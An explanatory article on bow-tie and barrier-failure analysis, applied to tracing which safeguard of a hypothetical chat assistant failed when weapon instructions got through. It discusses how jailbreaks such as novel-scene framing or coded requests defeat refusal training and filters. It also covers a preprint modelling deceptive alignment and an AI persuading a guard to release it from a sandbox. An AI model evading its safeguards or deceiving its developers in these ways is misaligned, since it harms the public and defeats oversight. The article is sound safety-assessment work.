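# Bow-tie and barrier-failure analysis for finding which safeguard an AI incident breached

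## What a bow-tie diagram shows

Bow-tie analysis, a method from industrial safety, uses one diagram to show how people can lose control of something dangerous, what harm can follow, and which measures are meant to prevent either. Oil companies, airlines and armed forces use it mostly to plan ahead, but it can also be used after an accident, which is the use that matters for AI. Suppose a chatbot gives a user working instructions for a weapon. Its developer had trained it to decline such requests, filtered its answers, and paid staff to review suspicious accounts. An investigator wants to know which of these measures failed and what the developer had claimed they would do. The investigator has to examine each measure separately, because the filter may have been off that day while the training worked as well as the developer had claimed.

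A bow-tie diagram is named for its shape. Causes on the left converge on a single event in the middle, and harms fan out from it on the right.

### The elements, on a storage tank

A petrol tank filled from a pipeline can illustrate every part of a bow-tie diagram. The *hazard* is the thing or activity that can cause harm if people lose control of it. DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, which Australia's defence aviation regulator wrote for its own field, requires analysts to describe the hazard in its controlled state and in some detail, so they would write "petrol in the tank during filling" rather than "petrol leak".

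The *top event* is the moment when the hazard gets out of control, before any final harm and while there is still time to act. Here it is petrol spilling over the tank's rim. According to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Bowtie* (2022), guidelines from the United Nations aviation agency, people often confuse the top event with the outcome, and there is no agreed definition of a good top event. One hazard can have several top events, each with its own diagram. For example, the same petrol could also escape if the tank floor rusted through.

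A *threat* is a cause that could lead to the top event if nothing stopped it. One threat to the tank is a delivery larger than the space left in it, and another is an open valve that lets a neighbouring tank drain into this one. DASA requires that each threat lead to the top event on its own, and it does not accept a failed barrier as a threat. A stuck level gauge, for example, puts no petrol in the tank, so it belongs on the diagram with the barrier it disables. ICAO adds that "threat" does not have its security meaning here, a distinction that matters in AI because the word often refers to an attacker.

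The *consequences*, on the right of the diagram, are the harms that could follow if nothing stopped them. DASA has analysts write each one as damage due to an event, such as "burns to workers due to burning vapour" or "polluted groundwater due to petrol in the soil". A *path* is a single line from a threat through the top event to a consequence.

Barriers sit on the paths. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to reduce risk, and a *barrier* is a safeguard that can, when it works, stop a path by itself. A high-level alarm on the tank is only a safeguard. A switch that senses the high level and shuts the inlet valve is a barrier, and so is the alarm together with an operator who hears it and has time to shut the valve. DASA makes the same distinction for fire, where detection alone is not a barrier but automatic detection with suppression is, because it detects, decides and acts. MOD's *Bow-Tie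 Diagram*, a guidance page from the British defence ministry, uses a broader definition. Its worked example, a fire in a ship's magazine, includes fire detection and written procedures among the barriers. The narrow definition is better for an investigator, because if a measure could never have stopped the path alone, its failure cannot by itself explain why the path stayed open.

A *prevention barrier*, such as the switch, stands between a threat and the top event, while a *mitigation barrier* stands between the top event and a consequence. The bund, a wall around the tank that holds spilled petrol, is a mitigation barrier that protects the groundwater. It doesn't stop vapour from drifting over the wall towards a spark, so it belongs only on the path to groundwater contamination.

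The last element is the *degradation factor*, a condition that weakens or disables a barrier. Examples are dirt on the level switch's float and a technician's habit of leaving the switch disconnected after tests. A degradation factor cannot cause the top event on its own. DASA recommends including them in the diagram sparingly, for real problems with the most important barriers.

Much depends on where the analyst places the top event, as a real case shows. *Bow-tie analysis of a fatal underground coal mine collision* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and Steiner, 2014) uses inquest evidence to diagram a death in a Queensland mine in 2007. A shuttle car, which carries coal away from the cutting machine, swung as it turned and pinned the cutting machine's operator against the tunnel wall. The forensic pathologist thought the operator had no serious injury at that point. The operator shouted at the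 driver to get the car off him. The driver moved the car back the other way, a direction in which the steering wheel works in reverse. The driver probably turned the wheel the wrong way, and the car crushed the operator.

The researchers chose a top event that came before the first contact: the driver's lack of awareness that the turn would endanger the operator. The confusing steering then made the consequence worse, and the researchers proposed redesigning it, among other measures. An analyst who chose the first contact as the top event would draw a different diagram, with the left side showing everything that could have kept the car and the man apart.

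The vocabulary varies as well:

| Term | On the tank | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Top event | Petrol passes over the rim | Initiating event (Burgess-Limerick and colleagues) |
| Threat | Delivery too large for the space left | Cause (DASA) |
| Prevention barrier | Switch that shuts the inlet valve | Preventative control (DASA) |
| Mitigation barrier | Bund that holds the spill | Recovery control (DASA) |
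| Degradation factor | Dirt on the switch's float | Escalation factor (ICAO); defeating factor (DASA); barrier decay mechanism (Burgess-Limerick and colleagues) |

### Fault tree and event tree

The two halves of a bow-tie diagram are simplified versions of two older techniques. A *fault tree* starts at the top event and works back through its causes, then their causes. Its branches meet at junctions of two main types, "and" and "or". The tank overflows if an oversized delivery arrives *and* the operator fails to stop it *and* the switch fails to shut the valve, *or* if petrol drains in from next door and nobody stops it. An *event tree* starts at the same point and works forward through a series of questions, such as whether the bund holds and whether the vapour reaches a spark. The tree splits at each question, and every branch ends in an outcome. Both trees contain the top event, so an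 analyst can join them there, as Pilkington explains in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*.

With figures on the branches the trees give frequencies. Suppose that ten deliveries a year are too large, that the operator misses one in a hundred of them, and that the switch fails on one in a hundred of those it should catch. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the tank overflows

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year,

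or once in a thousand years. A bund that leaks in one spill out of twenty brings pollution of the groundwater down to once in twenty thousand.

If the operator's gauge and the switch share one float, and it sticks during one oversized delivery in two hundred, that alone causes 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 overflows a year, or one every twenty years. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which two or more barriers fail for the same reason. It is easy to miss in a diagram that shows the barriers as two separate boxes. DASA's guidance has a related rule that a barrier must not depend on the thing that has gone wrong. For example, a system that runs on engine power cannot protect against engine failure.

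Most bow-ties contain no calculations. *The bowtie method* (De Ruijter and Guldenmund, 2016) accepts both qualitative and quantitative diagrams and proposes only that people state which kind theirs is. MOD notes that a qualitative diagram offers no way to judge whether the chosen safeguards are enough. ICAO adds that teams without data rely on expert opinion, so different teams may draw different diagrams. The lack of numbers matters less to an investigator than to a designer, at least at first, because the accident has already happened and the investigator's first job is to establish what each barrier did during it.

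### Where the diagram came from

The idea of a barrier is older than the bow-tie. According to ICAO, safety thinkers in the 1950s treated an accident as an unwanted release of energy that a barrier could hold back, and they put several barriers in a row as "defence in depth". *Developments in the Safety Science Domain and in Safety Management* (Swuste, van Gulijk and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea through the energy models of Gibson (1961) and Haddon (1964) to Johnson, who by 1970 had included barrier failure in his definition of an accident. Johnson's work led to the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a set of fault trees for the United States Atomic Energy Commission with the accident at the top and Haddon's energy model on one branch.

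The bow-tie shape appeared at about the same time, in a cause-consequence diagram that Nielsen devised in 1971 for the Danish Atomic Energy Commission to study reactor failures systematically. The diagram had trees on both sides of an unwanted event, and Swuste and colleagues regard it as a forerunner of the bow-tie. ICAO describes the bow-tie as a cause-consequence diagram turned on its side, with barriers added.

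It is harder to establish who first drew a diagram called a bow-tie. In the usual account, which Pilkington repeats, the earliest mention is in the notes of a hazard analysis course that the chemical company ICI presented at the University of Queensland in 1979. Sneddon (2018), in *Practical Application of Bowtie Analysis; Enhancing Traditional PHA*, gives a version of this account but calls the exact origins "a little hazy". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues took the account from the website of a bow-tie software product. They also give a rival account, in which the diagram arose simultaneously in Australia and the Netherlands in the early 1990s.

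A better source is *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history that Mark Latham, formerly of ICI Australia, wrote in 2017 for IChemE, the professional body of chemical engineers. James Hawksley, one of his informants, remembered David Gill of ICI presenting the bow-tie on a company course as early as 1975. Gill's paper was in the 1979 course notes, but staff at the University of Queensland received those notes only in 2007. The university is therefore probably part of the story because it later held the notes, not because the lecture took place there. The 1975 date is weaker than the 1979 one because Latham relied heavily on what former ICI people told him about their own firm some forty years later.

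Another of them, Derek Griffiths, recalled teaching the course with Gill in 1991 to people at Shell in the Netherlands who had never seen a bow-tie. Latham suggests only that this may have started Shell's interest. If it did, the rival account could fairly describe how the diagram spread and be mistaken only about its invention.

By then, Shell was already paying for research on accidents at the universities of Leiden and Manchester. In *The Human Factor*, Hudson (2014), who took part in the research, says it began in 1987. The psychologist James Reason also worked on it, and during those years he developed the *Swiss cheese model*, in which each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the American healthcare quality agency AHRQ, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body, where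 the slices include a convention for marking sides on scans, a check with the patient, and a second check in the operating room. Some holes are active failures, which are slips and mistakes by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, such as poor design or training, which can go unnoticed for years.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) finds that the Swiss cheese model took about ten years and several versions to develop, with direct influence from John Wreathall. Hudson credits the name to Rob Lee and recalls that he and Lee later combined the model with the bow-tie. The two go together easily. The slices in the Swiss cheese picture are usually unnamed, whereas a bow-tie puts each barrier on a particular path, so its author has to say what the barrier is meant to stop.

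Pilkington attributes companies' interest in bow-ties to the destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry found far too little understanding of hazards within operations. Shell was the first large company to adopt bow-ties, and others followed during the 1990s. The method then spread from oil and gas to aviation and defence. *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology* describes how the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, worked with industry specialists to build a series of bow-ties around seven main safety risks. MOD and DASA now have their own guidance. According to MOD's page, the technique originated in oil and gas as a way to develop safety cases. That origin is doubtful if Latham is right, but the diagram's link to AI is through safety cases.

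### Terms for AI incidents

Bow-tie diagrams don't transfer easily to AI. ICAO considers them most valuable for hardware and simple systems, with little or no software or human element, and sees a serious risk that they will oversimplify highly automated systems. An analyst must define a few terms before drawing one for a chatbot.

*Refusal training* is the part of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A *classifier* is a program, often a model itself, that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. Like the alarm on the tank, a classifier is only part of a barrier, which also needs something to block what the classifier flags.

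An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers. It runs code, uses websites or operates other software over many steps, often without human approval for each step. Developers commonly run agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from reaching outside systems.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes *safeguard claims*, which state what a barrier does, where it applies and how reliably it works. For the tank, one claim might be that the switch shuts the inlet valve before petrol reaches the rim, on every pipeline delivery, and fails no more than once in a hundred deliveries. A chatbot's developer might claim that a classifier and the block behind it stop typed English requests for weapon instructions, and miss no more than one in a thousand.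 It is easy to overlook where a claim applies. If the petrol drained in from the neighbouring tank, or the request came in Welsh, the barrier may have done nothing and the claim may still be true, because it didn't cover that case.

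## Drawing a bow-tie for an AI system

A hypothetical company offers a chat assistant to anyone who opens an account. The model behind it learned enough chemistry from textbooks and journals to explain how to make a chemical weapon, and the company has several safeguards to prevent it from doing so. An *input filter* runs a classifier on each message and blocks any it flags before they reach the model. Refusal training has taught the model to decline dangerous requests. An *output filter* checks each finished answer and withholds the dangerous ones. Staff also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and can suspend an account or report its holder to the police.

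An analyst drawing a bow-tie for this assistant first describes the hazard in its controlled state, as "a model that can explain how to make a chemical weapon, answering questions from the public". The top event is "dangerous content reaches a requester", where dangerous content means instructions detailed enough to follow.

Two threats lead to the top event: someone may ask for help with a weapon, or someone may ask an innocent question, about a historical gas attack for example, and get far too much detail in reply. A jailbreak belongs in the diagram as a degradation factor, something that weakens a barrier, rather than as a third threat. If the assistant had no safeguards, a plain request would work as well as a disguised one. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues, 2018), a slide deck presenting the industry book of the same name, gives similar advice about human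 error. Anyone who wants to enter "human error" as a threat should ask which barrier the error would defeat. By the same test, "the request is written as a scene in a novel" goes next to refusal training as a degradation factor.

The analyst writes two consequences on the right: "deaths due to an attack with a weapon made from the instructions" and "copies in circulation due to the requester publishing them".

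The barriers then go on the lines in the order they would act. The line from the deliberate request passes through the input filter, refusal training and the output filter. The line from the innocent question has only refusal training and the output filter, because the message contains nothing for an input filter to flag. Account monitoring and enforcement go on the line to an attack, because a requester who still needs help with later steps loses it when staff suspend the account. Suspension doesn't stop anyone from publishing instructions they already have, so the line to publication has no barrier, and the company can see this gap in the drawing before anything goes wrong.

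### Rules for the drawing

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, wanted to estimate the risk to a self-driving car from moment to moment. They needed bow-ties that a computer could calculate with, so they set strict rules for the structure:

- A diagram has exactly one top event, at least one threat and at least one consequence.
- Every event is a threat, the top event or a consequence, with no intermediate events.
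- Every barrier lies between a threat and the top event, or between the top event and a consequence.
- Lines join or divide only at the top event.
- All connections run forward in time, so there are no loops.

Under these rules, the analyst can't insert "the model writes a dangerous answer" as an event between refusal training and the output filter. Many bow-ties contain such intermediate events because people chain diagrams together, using a consequence in one part as a threat or top event in the next. Hartsell and colleagues split these chains into separate diagrams. The company could do the same by drawing a second bow-tie in which the threat is "a requester holds working instructions" and the top event is "someone makes the weapon".

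The rules have drawbacks. Lines can't join before the top event, so the output filter appears twice on the left side, once for each threat, although it is a single program and its failure would open both lines. The right side is the same for both threats, even though a student who learns too much about a historical attack is far less likely to build a weapon than someone who asked how to build one. Loops aren't allowed either, so although a requester whose message is blocked will often reword it and try again, the analyst has to count every rewording as a new attempt. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that bow-ties describe linear sequences and can't capture complex interactions between events. They consider this sufficient for many hazards that autonomous vehicles face, such as an obstruction in the road, but an obstruction doesn't respond to the car's braking the way a requester responds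 to being blocked.

### What qualifies as a barrier

So far the diagram contains whatever the company regards as protection, and industrial diagrams drawn this way can become very crowded. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper on the same book, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) show a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. They warn that having so many barriers gives managers a false sense of security. Testing the barriers properly, they say, typically leaves one to five on each line from a threat.

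The test in *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) requires a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, produced the book with the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry. CCPS calls it a "concept book", a category for techniques that are not yet standard practice or on which the industry has not yet agreed, so the test is expert advice and not an established standard.

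A prevention barrier is *effective* if it can stop the sequence that the threat starts without help from other barriers. CCPS also counts a mitigation barrier as effective if it reduces a consequence without stopping it. The stricter standard is better for an investigator on both sides of the bow-tie.

A barrier can be effective even if it sometimes fails. The input filter qualifies even if it misses one dangerous message in twenty, as long as it can stop the others by itself. But a barrier must also be available when the company needs it. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017), which summarises advice from the British professional body for ergonomics, gives the example of a wind from the south-east that would keep a fire away from fuel stored to the south-east of it. The wind works when it blows, but nobody can rely on it to blow during a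 fire. Similarly, the company can't rely on an output filter to catch a dangerous answer if it runs the filter on only one answer in fifty to save money.

Barriers on the same path are *independent* if no significant common-cause failure could affect two or more of them. Johnson and colleagues would count a plant's control system and its alarm as two barriers only if each has its own instruments. By the same reasoning, the assistant's two filters may not count as two barriers if the company trained both on the same collection of dangerous texts, because a topic missing from the collection could get past both.

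Johnson and colleagues also require a barrier to be independent of the threat. This is harder for an AI company to achieve than for a petrol tank operator, because a requester can see which messages the assistant blocks and adjust the next one, while rising petrol doesn't react to a level switch.

Cowley and colleagues call a barrier *auditable* if there is a way to check that it works and a standard of performance to check it against. The company can audit the output filter by feeding it a thousand dangerous answers and counting the ones it lets through. To audit refusal training, the company has to switch the filters off during the test, or the results will reflect all three barriers together.

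### Detect, decide, act

Some barriers are passive, such as the wall around a petrol tank, which works by being there. An active barrier has to respond to a change, so CCPS requires it to detect the change, decide what to do and act. Johnson and colleagues complain that analysts often list only one piece of equipment, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and leave out the pressure sensor and logic controller that make it close.

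The same mistake is easy to make with software. In the input filter, a classifier gives each message a score, a threshold turns the score into a decision, and a block keeps rejected messages from the model. If engineers set the classifier to record its scores but never connect the block, dangerous messages will reach the model even though the classifier works as designed.

On the right side of the diagram, this requirement reduces two barriers to one. Account monitoring detects suspicious patterns and enforcement acts on them, and neither could stop an attack alone. A member of staff decides whether to act on what monitoring detects, so the barrier depends on how quickly they decide. In McLeod and Randle's example of a performance standard, a crane driver who hears an overload alarm should understand it within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. The company needs a similar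 standard for its reviewers. If a requester needs another week of questions to finish the weapon, a review within a day can stop the attack, but a monthly review will probably come too late.

Refusal training is harder to classify, but it is an active barrier because the model has to recognise a dangerous request, decide to refuse it and write the refusal. These steps all happen inside one network, so nobody can point to the barrier's sensor, and an auditor can't easily test the steps separately. CCPS has another category, continuous barriers, which includes ventilation. *More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities* (2017), a conference abstract about the CCPS book, explains that these barriers only act, because their designers did the detecting and deciding in advance. Refusal training also takes place in advance, but the model still has to treat a dangerous message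 differently from a harmless one, whereas a fan runs the same way whatever is in the air.

### Red teaming, usage policies and training data

AI papers often use broader categories than "barrier". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) catalogues "risk management measures", which it defines as measures designed to lower risk either alone or in combination with others. One entry is documentation of how developers collected their data. The definition suits a catalogue and is close to the meaning of "safeguard", but an analyst who copied the entries onto a bow-tie would draw many barriers that could never stop a path by themselves.

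In *red teaming*, testers attack the assistant to find weaknesses before other people do. It isn't a barrier, because the testers don't intervene when a real request arrives. Its value depends on what the company fixes afterwards. Johnson and colleagues make much the same point about chemical plants, where audits, inspections and staff training influence many barriers but aren't barriers themselves. CCPS uses the term *degradation control* for a measure that helps protect a barrier from a degradation factor. A degradation control doesn't have to meet all the criteria for a barrier. If testers discover that requests written as scenes in a novel get past refusal training, and the company retrains the model, their work is a degradation control.

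A *usage policy* tells customers what they may not do with the assistant. It may discourage a curious person, but someone who wants a weapon will accept the terms and carry on, so the policy isn't effective in CCPS's sense. It still gives the reviewers criteria for deciding which accounts to suspend.

*Training-data filtering* is harder to judge. The company removes texts about chemical weapons from the training data so that the model can't learn from them. If this works completely, the model can't give the instructions to anyone, however they ask. The measure would then be passive, like the wall around the tank, and it wouldn't depend on either classifier. The company could audit it by testing what the model can explain with every other safeguard turned off.

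Training-data filtering is hard to place in this diagram because the hazard is a model that can explain how to make a chemical weapon. Filtering removes that hazard if it fully succeeds, but partial success leaves a smaller hazard that still needs barriers. The model may also regain the missing knowledge by searching the web or reading a paper that a requester pastes in. The analyst should normally record filtering in the description of the hazard, and draw it as a barrier only on a path where the company has shown that the model can't give a usable answer without the missing texts.

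| Safeguard | Detects | Decides | Acts | Place on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Classifier scores the message | Threshold on the score | Software blocks the message | Prevention barrier |
| Refusal training | Model recognises the request | Inside the model | Model writes a refusal | Prevention barrier |
| Output filter | Classifier scores the answer | Threshold on the score | Software withholds the answer | Prevention barrier |
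| Account monitoring with enforcement | Software flags a pattern | Reviewer judges the account | Staff suspend the account | Mitigation barrier |
| Red teaming | Nothing during a real request | Nothing | Nothing | Degradation control |
| Usage policy | Nothing | Supplies the reviewer's criteria | Nothing | Part of enforcement |
| Training-data filtering | Not needed if passive | Not needed if passive | Not needed if passive | Usually part of the hazard's description |

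### Moving the top event

The analyst could have chosen a different top event for the same assistant. If it were "the model writes a dangerous answer", the output filter would act after the top event and so become a mitigation barrier, even though the filter itself was unchanged. If it were "someone starts to make the weapon", account monitoring and enforcement would move to the left side of the diagram and become prevention barriers.

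| Top event | Prevention barriers | Mitigation barriers |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a dangerous answer | Input filter, refusal training | Output filter, account monitoring with enforcement |
| Dangerous content reaches a requester | Input filter, refusal training, output filter | Account monitoring with enforcement |
| Someone starts to make the weapon | Input filter, refusal training, output filter, account monitoring with enforcement | None |

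The move can change whether a measure qualifies as a barrier. CCPS would accept account enforcement on the right side of the diagram even if it only reduced the harm, but on the left side it would have to be able to stop the threat by itself. Enforcement can't do that when a requester has received everything in a single answer.

The choice of top event also changes what the company counts. A dangerous answer that the output filter catches is a loss of control followed by recovery if the company uses the earliest of these top events, but it is a successful prevention, and not a top event, if the company uses the middle one. Two companies with identical assistants could therefore report very different numbers of top events.

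McLeod and Randle list among the common faults of bow-ties a top event placed too far to the right, meaning too close in time to the final harm. "Someone starts to make the weapon" has that fault because it leaves the company with nothing to do afterwards. The choice between the other two is less clear. "Dangerous content reaches a requester" has the advantage of marking the point after which the company cannot take the content back.

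### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts in a year to get help with a weapon. The input filter misses 5% of them, refusal training fails on 10% of those that reach the model, and the output filter misses 10% of the dangerous answers. On average, 50 attempts get past the input filter, five of those produce a dangerous answer, and half an answer reaches a requester:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.5 successes a year.

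Hartsell and colleagues use the same calculation, which also gave the frequency of overflows for the petrol tank. They state the assumption behind it, which is that the barriers share no failure modes and that the success of one doesn't depend on the outcome of another. Without that assumption the calculation needs conditional probabilities:

P(all three fail) = P(input filter fails) × P(refusal fails, given that the input filter failed) × P(output filter fails, given that both others failed).

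The last of these can be very different from the output filter's ordinary miss rate. Suppose the company measured that rate on 1,000 dangerous answers, 900 in plain English and 100 in code. The filter missed 50 of the plain answers and 50 of the coded ones, so it missed 100 in all, or 10%. But the five answers that reach the filter in a real year are not a typical sample. They come from requests that have already got past a classifier and the model's training, perhaps because the requesters wrote in code and asked for a reply in code. If all five are in code, the filter misses half of them:

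1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2.5 successes a year.

That is five times the earlier figure, even though the 10% the company measured is still correct. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year rises from about 39% to about 92%. In the worst case the filter misses all five answers and adds no protection, and in the best case it catches all five. The company can't tell from the ordinary miss rate which case is closer to the truth.

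The company can find out by testing the output filter only on answers that have got past the other two barriers. At these rates, it would need about 20,000 attempts to collect a hundred such answers.

Hartsell and colleagues deal with part of the problem by letting failure probabilities vary with conditions. In their simulated self-driving car, emergency braking is less likely to succeed in heavier rain and doesn't work at all if the radar has failed. Over 600 simulated runs, their risk estimates correlated strongly with collisions. The company could use separate miss rates for plain English and for code. However, the researchers chose the weather in their simulations, whereas the company doesn't know how many requesters will write in code or what other disguises they will try.

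### Bow-ties in the AI literature

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries and recommended bow-tie analysis because it is simple and focuses on controls. They cite a 2022 example in which Chin used a bow-tie to map controls on the deployment of a harmful AI system. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simplistic on their own to give deep insight into catastrophic AI risks, which involve economic and political factors as well as technical failures. A bow-tie simplifies both kinds of tree, so the same objection applies to it. They advised using several techniques together.

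Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt the bow-tie, among other tools, to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that one model should both map how harm could come about and estimate how likely it is. They think public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook the dependence between events, the error that hid four-fifths of the successes in the example above. They also want experts to supply probabilities through a structured procedure with *calibration*, which checks whether events an expert rates at 10% happen about one time in ten.

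Lee, He and colleagues (2026) put the bow-tie to more practical use in *The Perils of Agency*. They interviewed 35 developers at IBM, all from different product teams, and had each draw a bow-tie for one risk their team had tried to reduce in an AI agent. The developers put the risk in the centre, then added causes with preventive controls and consequences with protective ones. Their controls included human oversight, limits on what an agent may do, and restricted access. Many of these worked by making the agent less autonomous, which also made it less useful.

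The developers also lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. Many relied on "agent policies", which are instructions in the prompt about what the agent may and may not do. These work only if the agent follows them, and one developer said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Some of the controls the developers drew would probably not count as barriers under the CCPS test, but Lee and colleagues used the diagrams to prompt discussion, not to test the controls. Their evidence is what developers at one company said they do.

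A preprint posted in June 2026 is more ambitious. It uses a bow-tie to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The diagram has six threats, each with two or three prevention barriers, and the calculation multiplies along each line and adds the six results. One of the threats is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. With the central values for that threat and its three barriers, the line contributes

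0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

The simulation repeats the whole calculation 1,000 times with values drawn at random from a range around each input. The median result is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That narrow range is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. The simulation draws each input separately, so a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. Setting all six threat probabilities to the low end of their ranges gives 8.2%, and setting them all to the high end gives 17.9%, both outside the 90% range. The analysis also assumes that the barriers are independent, although "scalable alignment techniques" appears as a barrier against three of the six threats. It counts red teaming and international governance as barriers too, with failure rates of about one in two.

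The inputs are weaker still. They come from published expert opinion, but according to the preprint's own notes, many of the figures do not appear in any source. The failure rate for sandboxing, for example, is inferred partly from accounts of a role-playing exercise in which a person pretending to be an AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it.

Inputs like these can support comparisons within the model, such as the finding that the result depends more on how likely the threats are than on any one group of barriers. They also give people who disagree a specific number to dispute. But they can't support 12.8% as a forecast, because nobody has observed the rates used to calculate it. McLeod and Randle doubt that numbers are worth the effort even for an ordinary alarm in a doctor's patient-record system, because so many things can defeat it. They see the value of a bow-tie in showing which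 controls people rely on. A company with logs of real attempts on its assistant can get better inputs than the preprint's by counting how many known attempts got past each barrier.

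## Tracing an incident through its barriers

Investigators start from the harm or the top event and work backwards. They establish the timeline, identify the path the incident took, list the barriers that should have been on it, assign each barrier a state, and ask why it was in that state. A company should draw its bow-tie before an incident happens. Wolters Kluwer's *Incident analysis methods*, a guide from a publisher of bow-tie software, warns that drawing the diagram afterwards makes it harder to think of everything else that could have happened.

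### Timeline, path and states

The timeline comes first because a barrier that works at nine o'clock can be out of action by ten. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter, describes a method in which each entry gives one actor, one action and one time, without judgemental adjectives. An entry for the petrol tank would read "the operator opened the inlet valve at 09:14", without calling the operator careless.

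BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) has a timeline of this kind. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. BP's investigators gave a source for each entry and put their own calculations in brackets. Readers can therefore see that instruments recorded the pressure rising in the drill pipe from 21:08, while a computer model estimated that oil and gas entered the pipe leading up to the rig at about 21:38. The records had gaps. Flow readings were unreliable for almost two hours that afternoon while the crew cleaned a tank, and the data stopped when the rig lost power at 21:49, seconds before the first explosion.

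The next step is to identify the path. BP considered three ways for oil and gas to have entered the well's steel casing: through the bottom section, through the casing itself, or through the seal at the top. The investigators chose the bottom section, partly because models of the flow fitted that route best. They therefore had to explain how two barriers in that section had failed, the cement and a device with one-way valves. Both could have been sound if the oil and gas had entered through the top seal.

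Investigators then list the barriers that should have been on the path, including any that nobody installed. The list needs to use the same terms as the bow-tie. Wolters Kluwer finds that people tend to describe barriers too specifically after an incident, which makes them hard to match to the original diagram. For the chat assistant, "output filter" is a better entry than "check on long answers in Portuguese", which can go in the notes.

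Each barrier then gets one of six states:

- **Held:** the barrier stopped the path.
- **Missing:** nobody ever put the barrier into operation.
- **Switched off:** the barrier existed but was out of service when the path reached it, either because someone had disabled it or because it had broken.
- **Bypassed:** the barrier was in working order, but the path went round it. Petrol that drains in from a neighbouring tank never passes the inlet valve.
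- **Overcome:** the barrier was in service and met the path, but did not stop it. A spill larger than the bund can hold overcomes the bund.
- **Detected without effective action:** something noticed the problem, but nobody and nothing acted on it in time.

A state describes what happened to the barrier, and the last step covers why. A level switch that a technician disconnected and one with a burnt-out relay are both "switched off", although the company would have to respond to each differently.

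### Why several safeguards failed at once

If the barriers stood in series, one after another on the same path, any of them could have blocked the path alone. The top event could therefore happen only if none of them blocked it, so the usual question after an incident, which safeguard failed, has no single answer.

When the petrol tank overflows after an oversized delivery, both the operator and the switch have failed to stop it. Either an attentive operator or a working switch would have prevented the spill. The last barrier is not more responsible than the others just because it is closest to the harm.

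BP's investigators used this reasoning for equipment under about 1,500 metres of water and kilometres of rock. They concluded that oil and gas had entered through the shoe track, the bottom section of the casing, and wrote that "both barriers in the shoe track must have failed". They inferred this without examining the cement or the valves, but could offer only possible explanations for why either had failed.

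The inference depends on identifying the path correctly. It shows only that the prevention barriers on that path did not hold. The word "failed" can suggest more than this, because a barrier may have been missing, switched off or bypassed without having any defect. A barrier may still have held on another path or during an earlier attempt, and a mitigation barrier can hold after the top event.

The number of failures is also a poor guide to the number of causes, because one stuck float can cause two failures. A day without an overflow doesn't show that both barriers work, because the operator may have caught an oversized delivery while the switch was disconnected. Investigators therefore end up with a set of failures, which they have to tell apart by the state and cause of each.

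### Four methods of analysis

*A novel investigation approach linking to risk assessment* (Pitblado and Fisher, 2012) explains why investigators returned to barriers. In the early 1990s, American regulators expected better management systems to make chemical plants at least five times safer. The improvement was much smaller, which the paper attributes to a lack of attention to barriers. Pitblado and Fisher worked for DNV, a Norwegian risk consultancy, and were presenting its barrier-based method, so they had a reason to favor that explanation.

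**Hazard-barrier-target analysis** is the simplest of the four methods. It divides an incident into the hazard, the target it could harm, and whatever separates them. *Appendix F Barrier Analysis*, guidance from the US Department of Energy, takes its definition of a barrier from the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, the set of fault trees that grew out of Johnson's work. Investigators following the guidance ask which barriers existed, whether they performed their functions, whether any were not working as designed, and whether the design was adequate. They follow most of these questions with "Why?", which leads them towards causes but without fixed levels to work through or a rule for when to stop.

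Tripod Beta came out of the research that Shell paid for at Leiden and Manchester. It breaks an incident into *trios*, each made up of a hazard, an object and the event that results when the hazard reaches the object. For the petrol tank, the hazard is the incoming petrol, the object is the tank and the event is the overflow. The event in one trio can become the hazard or object in another. For example, the overflow becomes a hazard if the spilled petrol can reach the groundwater. According to the Energy Institute's *What is Tripod Beta?*, investigators build this model as they gather evidence and use it to decide what to look for next.

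Wolters Kluwer's *Tripod Beta* classifies each barrier as failed, missing or effective, and traces a failed barrier back to the organisation in three steps. The *immediate cause* is the human act that broke the barrier, such as a technician leaving the level switch disconnected after a test. The *precondition* is the circumstance that encouraged the act, such as the technician rushing to another site. The *underlying cause* lies in the organisation, which may have scheduled more tests than its technicians could do.

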